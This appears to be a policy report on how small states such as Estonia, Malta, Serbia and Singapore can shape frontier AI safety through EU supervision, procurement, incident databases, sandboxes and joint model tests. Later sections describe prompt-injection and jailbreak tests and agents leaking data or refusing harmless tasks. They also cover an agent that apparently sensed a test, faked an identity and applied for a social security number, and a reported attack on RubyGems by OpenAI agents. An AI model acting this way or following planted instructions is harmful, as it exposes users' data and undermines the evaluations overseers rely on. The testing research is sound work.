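Small states that rely on the EU to supervise models need to know whether it does so. The AI Office used its new powers quickly, but mainly to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found supervision very cooperative until then. Now the office expected providers to have their documentation ready, to have appointed a representative, and to have signed the code of practice or complied in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

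More than 30 providers received requests, according to Cornelißen. Most had not yet been talking to the office informally. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had received a request. A formal request is more useful than informal talks because a company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine.

By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The companies may have granted access voluntarily, so the testing does not prove that the AI Office has used its power to demand it.

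The following day, researchers published an account of an attack that OpenAI agents carried out in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. When a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier replied that it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Before ordering a recall, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

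No fine, restriction or recall had become public by early December. Four months is a short time, and EU competition cases against technology companies often take years. The office's size may be a more lasting problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, slightly more than the number of providers that received the first requests.

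The office also learns about some incidents late. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had found out about the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office has since opened a complaint form for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

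There is no public evidence yet that a developer changed a model because of these requests. The requests may have prompted companies to finish overdue documents or report incidents they would otherwise have kept private. A small state that leaves frontier models to the AI Office is therefore relying on a body with strong powers but little record of using them. Small states lack the staff to do the job better, so their most useful contribution may be information.

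### Banks and their supervisor

A small authority has the best chance of enforcing a rule against companies that already depend on that authority. Banks are the clearest example because they need a licence. They will usually check their AI suppliers if the financial supervisor tells them to, even when the instruction is only guidance.

In 2026, the UAE's Central Bank issued a guidance note on AI to the financial companies it licenses. It requires an annual cybersecurity review of outside AI providers by qualified external experts. Schwab and colleagues classify the note as soft law, but an expert who reviewed their findings said it works like hard law, because a bank that ignores it puts its licence at risk. They also found the same kind of leverage in other countries. Of the 21 provisions in five documents on finance, 15 were recommendations from a body that could enforce them.

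Suppose a bank in Abu Dhabi runs its customer service on an American model. The Central Bank can't order the developer to do anything, but it can require the bank to have the supplier reviewed. The bank then asks the developer for evidence about security. Large software companies already prepare audit reports for business customers, so the developer will probably send an existing one. The bank may end up better protected against data theft, while the model stays the same.

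The supervisor could go further and tell banks not to use a model unless its developer reports serious failures to customers. A developer might agree to this to keep the banks' business. But a bank's use of a model is unlikely to reveal biological or loss-of-control risks, and a supervisor whose job is to protect depositors may have no mandate to ask about them. Estonia can add less here because EU law already requires its banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to report major technical incidents.

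### Conditions on what the state buys

A ministry that buys an AI service can also write safety conditions into the contract without waiting for parliament. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), based on work with eleven countries and territories, concludes that many of the most important decisions about AI are made in procurement offices and vendor contracts rather than in policy documents.

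Under Japan's guideline, officials use check sheets to examine a generative AI system before they put it into service and again after a major update to the model. Agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must consider questions closer to frontier risk, namely whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation.

A contract can set a much larger penalty than Serbian misdemeanour law allows, and the buyer can also withhold payment or cancel. But a ministry often buys from a local reseller or from a firm like the one in Belgrade that built the clinic's assistant. These suppliers can promise to pass on information about the model, but they can't promise to retrain it.

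The sums are also small. If the Serbian state bought 50,000 subscriptions at the $240 a year assumed earlier, it would spend $12 million a year, or 0.04% of the developer's assumed revenue. Mohamed Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, describes such contracts as a rounding error for a global supplier. He adds in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff. He recommends that neighbouring countries bargain together and share technical experts.

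A small buyer will do best with conditions that are easy for the supplier to meet. Leicht distinguishes between procurement rules that require evidence from any supplier and rules that favour domestic companies, which he considers a step towards protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no rules favouring domestic companies in their sample. Serbia could ask for the results of safety evaluations, advance notice when the developer replaces the model, and prompt warning of serious incidents. Shareef proposes a similar notice for changes that affect who qualifies for a public service. With advance notice of a new model, the Novi Sad clinic could test it in Serbian before patients used it. Testing would make the clinic safer, and the clinic could report any dangerous weakness it found in the model.

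### Passing incident records to Brussels

If a country can't penalise a developer itself, it can send its evidence to an authority with that power. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on Iradukunda, suggest that a state keep its own database of serious AI incidents and share it with the EU's AI Office. If the database used the same categories of harm as the EU's code of practice, officials at the Office could compare its entries with reports from developers. The officials could then question the developer, evaluate the model or require changes.

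A national database could fill a gap in current law. Every reporting duty in the study concerned only what one company or public body could see in its own operations. If three developers' models failed in the same way, each developer might report only its own case or decide it was too minor to report. The database could show that the three cases were related. A small country has an advantage here because the people who run its hospitals, banks and ministries often know one another and can agree on a single form.

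A useful record would need to include the exact version of the model, what the user asked for, what the system did, and whether anyone could reproduce it. An evaluation unit of 36 people would have trouble using a record without these details. Hospitals would also have to remove patients' names before the record left the country.

Serbia could submit a complaint under the EU AI Act without joining the EU, because the Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach do so. The AI Office decides what to do with the complaint. An Estonian authority has a stronger position because it can formally ask the Commission to use its powers. Either country could also alert the panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office.

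Iradukunda warns that in such partnerships the better-resourced side tends to set the agenda and the methods. The AI Office might, for example, take Serbian records without telling Serbia what it found. A short written agreement could require the Office to reply within a fixed time. No developer is publicly known to have changed a model because of a small state's incident record yet, so the proposal is promising but untested. It also costs little and, unlike a fine or a ban, gives the developer no reason to leave the country.

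### Incidents that set off no alarm

Incident records depend on somebody noticing that an event is worth recording, and older rules often direct attention to other kinds of events. Financial and privacy laws require a bank to report suspicious payments, stolen data and failed computer systems. The bank may have no duty to report an AI incident that involves none of these, however serious it is.

If a customer of the Abu Dhabi bank persuaded its chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, no money would move, no personal data would leak, and the chatbot would keep working without interruption. The bank's staff might delete the conversation or ask the local contractor to block similar questions. The Central Bank and the AI Office might not hear about it, and the same model would keep answering such questions in other products.

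Regulators can keep an existing reporting channel and change what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial companies to report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. India's computer emergency team has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that companies must report within six hours. A financial supervisor could similarly tell banks to report whenever a model gives dangerous help or takes an unauthorised action.

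That would still cover only banks. A school, a logistics company or a person at home could see the same failure and have no duty to report it. To cover them all, a government would need a general law on AI incidents and, again, an authority that people know about and companies take seriously.

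## Testing grounds: what a small state can learn for others

Few governments have experience of a general duty to report AI incidents, so nobody knows how best to write one. A small state could try first. Larger states could copy its law with some confidence if it worked, and a failure would affect relatively few people. Estonia has promoted itself as a testing ground for years. The foreword to the report of Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) describes the country as a potential role model and testbed for the rest of the world.

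The argument rests on four premises:

1. A small state can pass a law quickly.
2. It can measure what the law achieves.
3. The result would hold in a larger state.
4. Somebody in the larger state will use it.

### Sandboxes, pilot laws and technical tests

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under its supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials of medicines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016 for financial technology firms. By 2023 there were about 100 worldwide, in fields ranging from driverless cars to legal services.

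Many fintech regulators suspend some rules for firms in their sandboxes, but most participants in the AI Act's sandboxes still have to obey all the usual laws. A firm that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people.

A pilot law applies to everyone it covers, not just to volunteers, and expires on a set date unless parliament renews it. Japan started a sandbox as a three-year trial in 2018 and made it permanent in 2021, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia opens Latitude59 with sandbox framework for legal exemptions*.

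Engineers also use "sandbox" for the computers and software on which they test an AI system. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) distinguishes this technical environment from the supervised legal process. Engineers can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers without involving a regulator, but they won't learn from this whether a law works. Singapore's assurance sandbox is mainly for technical testing.

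Firms usually apply to a sandbox because an existing rule gets in their way, so regulators mostly learn whether they can relax that rule. Japan's sandbox, for example, helped open up commercial drone flights and move property transactions online. To reduce frontier risk, governments more often need to know whether a new duty works. Few firms will volunteer for a new duty, so a pilot law is a better way to test one.

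### Estonia's robot law

In October 2017 Estonia's economy ministry was working on the status of AI in legal disputes. Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person* (2017) reports that one proposal would have created a "robot-agent", something between a legal person and property. A legal person, such as a company, can own things, sign contracts and be sued. The practical question was who should pay when, for example, a delivery robot injures a pedestrian and its maker, owner and user blame one another.

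The first full draft of Estonia's "kratt law" went out for public discussion on 16 October, a government digital adviser said in Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*. Estonians named it after a creature from folklore that works for its master but needs watching. According to Invest in Estonia's *AI and the Kratt Momentum*, opinion a year into the debate favoured one general rule on liability for algorithms over separate rules for each industry.

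In May 2019 the taskforce rejected both legal status for AI and a single kratt law. It argued that AI systems were still tools that carried out tasks set by humans, so a person or organisation could answer for them. Giving them a separate status would create "illusionary legal certainty" without settling who was liable. The taskforce proposed smaller changes instead:

- The state should answer for harm done by the AI it uses, and should not be able to escape by blaming the software's maker or faulty data.
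- Whoever benefits from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even unpredictable ones, though they may be able to share the cost with the maker.
- Lawmakers should review the burden of proof, because a consumer may find it technically impossible to show how software caused the damage.

Nyman-Metcalf recounts in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that Estonia gave up on a general national AI law in 2021, once the Commission said it would propose one for the whole EU, and worked on the EU law instead. After four years of debate, Estonia had no kratt law whose effects anyone could measure. It did have a careful legal analysis, and deciding against a bad idea is useful. But lawyers in a large country could have written the same analysis without any experiment.

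It is also hard to show that anyone else used it. The European Parliament suggested in February 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", but by October 2020 it opposed legal personality for AI. Its position had converged with the small state's, but it may have changed its mind for its own reasons.

Estonia now has less freedom to experiment because the AI Act applies there directly, but it can still act where EU law leaves room. In June 2026 the government decided to create identity codes for AI agents (Estonian Government, *Prime Minister Michal*, 2026). The codes would let an agent act for a person or company within set limits and let others check what it did. If foreign websites required such codes, investigators could trace a misbehaving agent to its owner more easily. The codes would help less with loss of control, since an agent that gets round its operator's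 limits might also act without its code.

### Malta's certificates

In October 2019 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, the country's technology regulator, published its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* for what it called the world's first national AI certification programme. The scheme extended one that Malta had already built for blockchain systems. Registered auditors examine a system, and the authority certifies that the system does what its makers intend.

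The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's certification scheme is voluntary, its chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, told Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*. The authority later proposed a version that takes account of how risky a system is. There is little public evidence of demand for certificates. The authority's *Mark of Credit* (2026) documents one level 1 award, given to another part of the Maltese state, the environment ministry, for an AI pilot in utilities in April 2026, six and a half years after the scheme's launch.

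Malta's scheme supports the premise about speed but not the one about measurement. To find out whether certification makes AI safer, researchers would have to compare failures in many certified systems with failures in uncertified ones, and account for careful firms being more likely to apply.

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to assess whether those systems comply. Ahern shows that the EU took this approach from its own product safety laws, although the headline of Brincat's interview suggests that it followed Malta's example.

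### What sandbox studies have measured

Sandboxes have produced more data, but mostly about money. In the best-known study, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, found that British fintech firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that did not enter, and were about 50% more likely to raise any. Sandbox firms also survived longer and obtained more patents.

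None of these outcomes measures safety. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) notes that the BIS economists warned that their results did not prove sandboxes were good for society overall. Investors may also have treated admission as a stamp of approval. The Financial Conduct Authority's own 2017 review did mention consumer protection, but its evidence was partly that officials had worked with firms to design safeguards. Evidence that fewer customers lost money would have been more convincing.

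The closest thing to evidence on safety is discouraging. Allen cites research by the law professor Doug Sarro, who found that regulators overseeing Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from securities trading, or after consumers had suffered serious harm. Close supervision did not make them good at anticipating new dangers, which regulators of frontier models need to do.

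Sandboxes are also expensive to run. In a 2019 report by a UN adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed. The report concluded that an office giving advice to firms could answer most of the same questions more cheaply. A state with a few dozen AI specialists therefore has a strong reason to consider an advice office first.

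There is also little sign that test results from one country are useful in others. An international network of financial regulators tried to run tests in several countries at once. It received 38 applications and approved nine, and two firms reached live testing. The network has not run another round.

Research on other policies suggests where to run an experiment so that others can learn from it. *From Local to Global* (2019) compares the results of one natural experiment on family size across many countries and years. Results from one place best predicted results in similar places. The site that predicted the others with the lowest average error was the United States in 1980, which was near the middle of the range on the characteristics studied. Estonia is unusual because its people already deal with the state mostly online, so a reporting form that works there might fail in a German hospital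 that still uses fax machines.

### The sandboxes that the AI Act requires

Every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states, by 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus moved this deadline from August 2026. *MARLA* (2026) points out that one of the sandboxes' official aims is to learn about regulation from evidence.

When Ahern surveyed the member states in June 2025, only Spain was running a sandbox. Sixteen states, including Estonia and Malta, had published no detailed plans. Malta has since given its Digital Innovation Authority responsibility for a sandbox. Estonia announced an AI Testbed in February 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Estonia Launches AI Testbed to Support Safe, Trustworthy Development*). An applicant first discusses its system's risks and legal duties with officials. If they accept the project, it follows its own test plan, with access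 to secure data and powerful computers, and may receive a written report at the end. The service is free for government agencies and smaller companies. Real-world tests were due to start in the second half of 2026.

Spain has shown how a sandbox can help people outside it. It chose 12 high-risk systems from 44 applications, covering uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and patient monitoring. In December 2025 the Spanish authority published compliance guidelines based on the experience (Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*). A company in Tallinn can read them without joining the sandbox. But Spain, with almost fifty million people, is not a small state. The guidelines also explain only how to follow existing rules, not whether those rules prevent harm.

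These sandboxes are also designed for products, not for frontier models. Lithuania's, for example, serves small and medium-sized Lithuanian companies (Walless' *Regulatory AI Sandbox in Lithuania* (2026)). A frontier developer that wanted supervised testing of its own chatbot would more naturally go to the AI Office, which can now open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. Estonia may learn a lot about medical software from its testbed, but it is unlikely to get to examine a new frontier model there.

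### Why a small state learns little about catastrophes

Even a perfectly run trial would face a problem of numbers. Suppose 50 serious AI incidents of a certain kind happen worldwide each year, spread evenly across the world's 8.2 billion people. Serbia, with 6.6 million, would expect:

50 × 6.6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.04 incidents a year

That is about one every 25 years. If Serbia passed a law against such incidents and then had five years without one, it would have learned almost nothing about whether the law works. The chance of five years without an incident would be 82% with no law and 90% with a law that halved the risk. An official who initially thought the law was equally likely to halve the risk or have no effect should become only about 52.5% confident that it works.

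Serbia would need about 75 years without an incident before it could reasonably rule out that the law had no effect, because a run that long would happen only 5% of the time if the law did nothing. The other test cases would need to wait similarly long, but the EU as a whole would not.

| Place | One incident expected every | Incident-free period needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 117 years | 350 years |
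| Singapore | 27 years | 81 years |
| Serbia | 25 years | 75 years |
| United Arab Emirates | 15 years | 45 years |
| European Union | 4 months | 13 months |

Real incidents would be spread less evenly, and AI will change beyond recognition in far less than 75 years. The table is also too favorable to small states, because frontier models would probably cause far fewer than 50 catastrophes a year.

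Frontier models also make the law's effect harder to measure. Researchers would normally compare Serbia with a similar country that had no such law. But if a developer retrained its model because of the law, the other country would get the safer model too. Both countries would then have the same number of incidents, and the law would appear to have failed.

### Forms, deadlines and drills

A small state can learn much faster about the procedures that safety rules depend on. For example, a health ministry could give half its hospitals one incident form and the other half a shorter one, then stage 100 mock AI failures in each group. Suppose staff reported 50 of the failures on the long form and 70 on the short one. If the forms were equally good and each report were independent, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. Colleagues in one hospital tend to behave alike, so the ministry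 would need a somewhat larger trial, but it could still get an answer within months.

It could test deadlines in the same way. A three-day limit might bring in reports sooner, while a 15-day limit might give staff time to identify the model version and try to reproduce the failure. Officials could count how many reports in each group were complete enough for the AI Office to use.

Drills can test what happens after somebody notices a problem. A financial supervisor could plant a dangerous answer in a bank's chatbot records, such as the virus instructions imagined earlier, and see whether staff report it and how long the report takes to reach someone who can contact the developer. A drill may reveal, before anyone is harmed, that nobody answers the emergency number at weekends.

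Some of these results would carry over better than others. A question on the form that nurses in Serbia misunderstand may well confuse nurses in Germany too, but a larger country cannot copy a solution that depended on a Serbian official calling a former classmate at another ministry.

Someone also has to want the results. The most promising user is the AI Office, which could adopt a form or deadline that had already worked in a trial, but it would need comparable results. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), which describes open-source software for sandbox tests, argues that the evidence must be traceable and reusable in other member states. An early trial of the software led to an improvement in the system under test, which is encouraging, though it was only one pilot.

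Serbia is well placed to test rules because its AI law will be temporary. Parliament could make part of that law a two-year trial of incident reporting and require that the results be published. Estonia could run voluntary drills without changing any law. If the AI Office used what the two countries learned, a developer might have to investigate a dangerous failure within days instead of weeks.

### Competing with lighter rules

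A government that calls itself a testing ground may really be trying to attract companies with weaker rules. Ahern and Marcelin warn that AI developers could seek out the least demanding sandbox in the EU. Regulators may also grow too close to the firms they have chosen. Allen argues that a regulator who wants "its" firms to succeed can start promoting them, and may be reluctant to share bad results with other countries.

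Estonia is open about its commercial motive. Alongside the AI Testbed, it is building a separate scheme that would give companies exemptions from current law. ComplexDiscovery quotes Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, as saying that the country is turning regulation into "our competitive advantage". The state innovation lab running the scheme expects participating companies to raise almost €1.7 billion over ten years, about €220 million more than similar companies outside it. The lab also says that participants are 50% more likely to attract investment, the same figure that the BIS study found in Britain. Neither the lab's estimates nor the BIS study measures harm.

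This worry is serious for driverless cars and medicine delivery, where Estonian exemptions could expose people to new risks. It is less serious for frontier models. Estonia cannot exempt a developer from Article 55, and the AI Office supervises those duties wherever in the EU the developer has its representative. Most small states outside the EU have no binding duties on frontier developers that they could relax. A state with large data centres has more to offer developers, because it could be lenient about security or inspections at the sites where they train and run their models.

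Within the EU, weak supervision of sandboxes could still do some damage. A firm could spend months in a lenient sandbox and then present its final report to customers as proof of safety, although the Act gives the report no such status. Authorities can suspend a test if they find serious risks, and must tell the AI Office when they do, but a regulator that is eager for investment may hesitate. In Malta the same body is, in its own words, "both the regulator and promotor" of new technologies. A safer arrangement would give the two jobs to different bodies and publish the results of failed tests as well as successful ones.

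## Singapore: testing models and bringing researchers together

Singapore's technology agency has the same double role as Malta's. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes itself in its *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveller". Since 2022 it has published a long series of methods for testing AI but has required almost nobody to use them. If a small state can influence frontier developers without binding rules, Singapore is the most likely place to find evidence of it.

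### What Singapore has built

IMDA launched AI Verify, its oldest testing tool, in 2022. A company answers questions about how it manages an AI system, such as whether a person can override it, and runs software that checks the system for problems like unfair treatment of one group. The company can show the resulting report to customers, but AI Verify sets no pass mark. IMDA later extended the framework to generative AI. Schwab and colleagues note that AI Verify is one of very few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks. Apart from the EU's, the 2025 version has the only provision in their sample that deals with CBRN risk before a model is released. Engineers can test language models with Moonshot, a free program that sends a model many prompts and scores the replies.

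In May 2024 Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The institute tests models and works on better ways of testing them, mostly with similar bodies abroad. Developers do not have to give it anything. The firmest commitment in this area is the government's pledge, in its 2023 national AI strategy, to test frontier models itself.

The assurance sandbox began as a pilot in 2025. AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, as its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes. The firms tested finished applications, because a product can fail at many points where the model connects to a company's own data and software. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a similar exercise, in which a testing firm examined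 Singapore Airlines' search assistant. The digital ministry also wanted the pilot to help the market for third-party testing grow, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

IMDA used the pilot's lessons to write its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines for companies that build products such as chatbots. More than 60 companies commented on it. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the draft covered four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to get round a product's safeguards.

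A second kit, for AI agents, followed in October 2026. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that testers check whether an agent got the right result, and also which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it kept to its permissions. More than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, advised on the kit. On the same day, IMDA accredited its first five testing firms. A firm must pass a technical, operational and financial evaluation to be accredited, but it can sell tests without accreditation.

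Two voluntary frameworks give organisations more general advice, one on generative AI (2024) and one on agents (January 2026). The agent framework is for organisations that deploy agents rather than those that train the underlying models. Its main message, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, is that humans are ultimately accountable for what agents do.

Schwab and colleagues counted 13 relevant instruments in Singapore, with 27 provisions. Three of the instruments are hard law, and two of those govern a single sector. One of the three bans realistic fake videos of election candidates and lets the official in charge of the election order their removal. None of the three requires frontier developers to assess or evaluate their models. Singapore's health authorities ask for evaluation of the model itself in three provisions, which is rare for a sectoral regulator, but they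 cannot enforce those provisions.

### Chatbots in ten languages

Singapore has had more influence abroad through joint tests with other governments' institutes, which belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first trial, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore then led a larger exercise to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages.

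*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The testers collected 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain helped translate the prompts into nine languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set.

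Singapore's institute ran the prompts through Moonshot. Another language model, the "judge", marked each reply as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language then marked the replies too. Where the judge's mark and the human mark differed, the human mark counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of them.

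English was not always the safest language, which Vij and colleagues call surprising. On privacy, both models had lower acceptability rates in English than in their best language, by about 8% for one and about 14% for the other.

One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model under test recommended legal advice but also explained what the sample needed to contain and how to store it. The judge model wrongly accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning. The human marker rejected it because the detail would help somebody test the man's DNA. Such disagreements were common, and the judge differed from the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese replies.

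### Agents with access to tools

The network's next exercise tested agents, which can send emails or move money as well as answer questions. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, July 2025) first described it. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on cyberattacks.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which each agent used simulated tools, so that a failure could not harm anyone. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as publishing a list of posts when one of them contained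 a password.

| | Language exercise | Agent exercise (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Two open-weight models | One large closed model, one smaller open-weight model |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Size of full test set | 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average acceptable or passed | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Judge models' disagreement with people | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

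The agents' low pass rates do not always reflect dangerous behavior. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some harmless tasks, could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in this kind of tool failure. The pass rate therefore measures both safety and competence, and an agent could raise its score by getting better at using tools.

The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, not counting translation errors. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages, and most of the gaps between languages are too small to interpret.

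Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real office. Tests for loss-of-control risks have the same problem.

The British-led part of the exercise raised another doubt about Singapore's results. Testers gave two agents ten attempts at each of 79 hacking puzzles. One agent solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other agent had similarly mixed results on 39. Singapore ran each task only once, so a repeat could produce noticeably different figures.

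South Korea and Singapore later ran a smaller test together. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reports that agents could leak sensitive data during routine office tasks even when nobody was trying to trick them.

### Did the tests find anything developers had missed?

The published results do not show which failures were new to Google or Mistral, because neither exercise compared its findings with the developers' internal tests. Vij and colleagues concede that developers may already have known about some of the problems, and say the detailed examples in each language are the useful part. That is plausible, because a developer may know in general that its safeguards are weaker in Kiswahili but have no set of checked Kiswahili replies to train on.

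The language exercise also tested one model whose developer officially supported only English. A weakness in Telugu would matter to people in India who used the model in that language, but the developer had not promised to support it.

Both groups of testers kept the scores anonymous. The language study names its two models but not which one did worse, and the agent study does not name its models at all. There is also some doubt about which models the language study tested, because Vij and colleagues describe both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2 but not the openly released Mistral Large, which has 123 billion. Anonymity probably makes it easier for institutes to work with companies, and the testers were mainly trying to improve their methods. But a hospital choosing between the two models cannot use the results to pick the safer one, so the developer with the worse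 score loses no customers.

The exercises also covered few of the most serious frontier risks. Fraud and leaked passwords are serious, and hacking is closer to the concerns of 2026, but neither exercise tested whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Leaving this out may be sensible, because publishing such prompts in ten languages could itself be dangerous.

### The Singapore Consensus

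American and Chinese researchers rarely write AI safety documents together. In April 2025 Singapore hosted both at a conference on AI safety research, while thousands of machine-learning specialists were in the city for an academic meeting. The more than 100 participants came from 11 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and academics from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

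A committee worked from a draft based on existing research, especially the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The committee included the computer scientists Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. After participants commented on the draft, the organisers revised it and published it on 8 May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

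Despite its title, the document does not rank problems from most to least urgent. It sorts them into three groups:

- assessing risk, which includes measuring dangerous capabilities and forecasting their effects;
- developing trustworthy systems, which includes specifying what a system should do and checking that it does it;
- controlling systems after release, which includes monitoring them and being able to intervene or shut them down.

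The groups are layers of defence. If developers fail to train a model to refuse a dangerous request, a monitor may still catch the reply.

Rivals can share some safety research without giving each other much of a competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share information about safety, because a crash can damage confidence in flying generally. American and Chinese developers could similarly share methods for detecting dangerous behaviour without revealing how they trained their models. It is not always clear which research can be shared this way, because a method that finds a model's hidden capabilities might also help its developer improve them.

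The consensus provided no funding and set no deadlines, and participants did not commit their employers to anything. About two months later, the network published its first account of the agent exercise, which fits the consensus's call for better risk assessment. But the institutes had been running joint tests since 2024 and would probably have continued anyway. No developer has publicly said that it moved researchers or money to a problem because the consensus listed it.

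The conference reached people from the United States and China, while no institute from either country took part in the joint language and agent tests. Both countries can accept a meeting of scientists more easily than a test by government bodies. Such a meeting also achieves less, because a researcher who agrees with a list of priorities may have no say over when a company releases a model.

### A playbook for 108 countries

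Singapore has also tried to help countries with fewer resources. It helped set up the Forum of Small States at the United Nations in 1992, and by 2024 the forum had 108 members. When Singapore asked them about their difficulties with AI, they mentioned a lack of money, small home markets, too little data and a shortage of experts. Singapore and Rwanda then collected examples of what members were doing and published them as the AI playbook in September 2024. Twenty-four other countries, including Estonia, Malta, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, contributed or gave feedback.

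Most of the playbook is about using AI. Estonia, for example, describes a master's programme and training for civil servants, and Singapore describes how it retrains workers. One of the four chapters covers trust and safety, and another international cooperation. A ministry with three officials could save time by adapting a training course or a set of principles instead of writing its own.

The playbook contains no demands on frontier developers such as OpenAI or Google. Officials who understand AI will still ask better questions when they buy it, and a group of 108 states might later act together. In a more practical contribution, Estonia's economy ministry recommends that small states make what they build open-source and reusable across borders, as Singapore did with Moonshot.

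### Does measurement have to come before rules?

A developer can legally ignore Singapore's frameworks and kits. It can also decline tests, or read the results and change nothing. Critics of voluntary methods therefore have a strong case, especially since Singapore's testing institute has no enforcement powers.

Defenders can reply that a law requiring safety tests is of little use until people agree on how to run them and what counts as passing. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues supports this. Safety testing appears in 21 of the provisions they studied, more than any other kind of test, but most provisions that call for a test set no benchmark or threshold. The most direct way to test for CBRN uplift is human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, but only two provisions in twenty jurisdictions include it, one from the EU and one from Britain.

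In the joint exercises, judge models disagreed with people on up to 41% of tasks, so a company fined because a judge model had marked its agent unsafe could point to that disagreement. Human markers would be more reliable, but Seah and colleagues found that they too sometimes disagreed about whether a task was malicious. A binding test would therefore need better instructions for markers.

But the reply goes too far if it means governments must wait. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires evaluations without specifying the tests in the statute. Methods can improve while the duty is in force, and the duty gives companies a reason to improve them. Waiting is also risky because the models change. In the 2025 exercise, many agents failed because they could not operate a simulated tool, but a year later agents were breaking into real companies.

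Measuring AI risks before regulating them reduces those risks only if someone eventually sets requirements based on the measurements. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI proposed a baseline set of required safety tests, to be followed by a system for accrediting testers. Singapore now has accredited testers, but using its testing kits is still voluntary.

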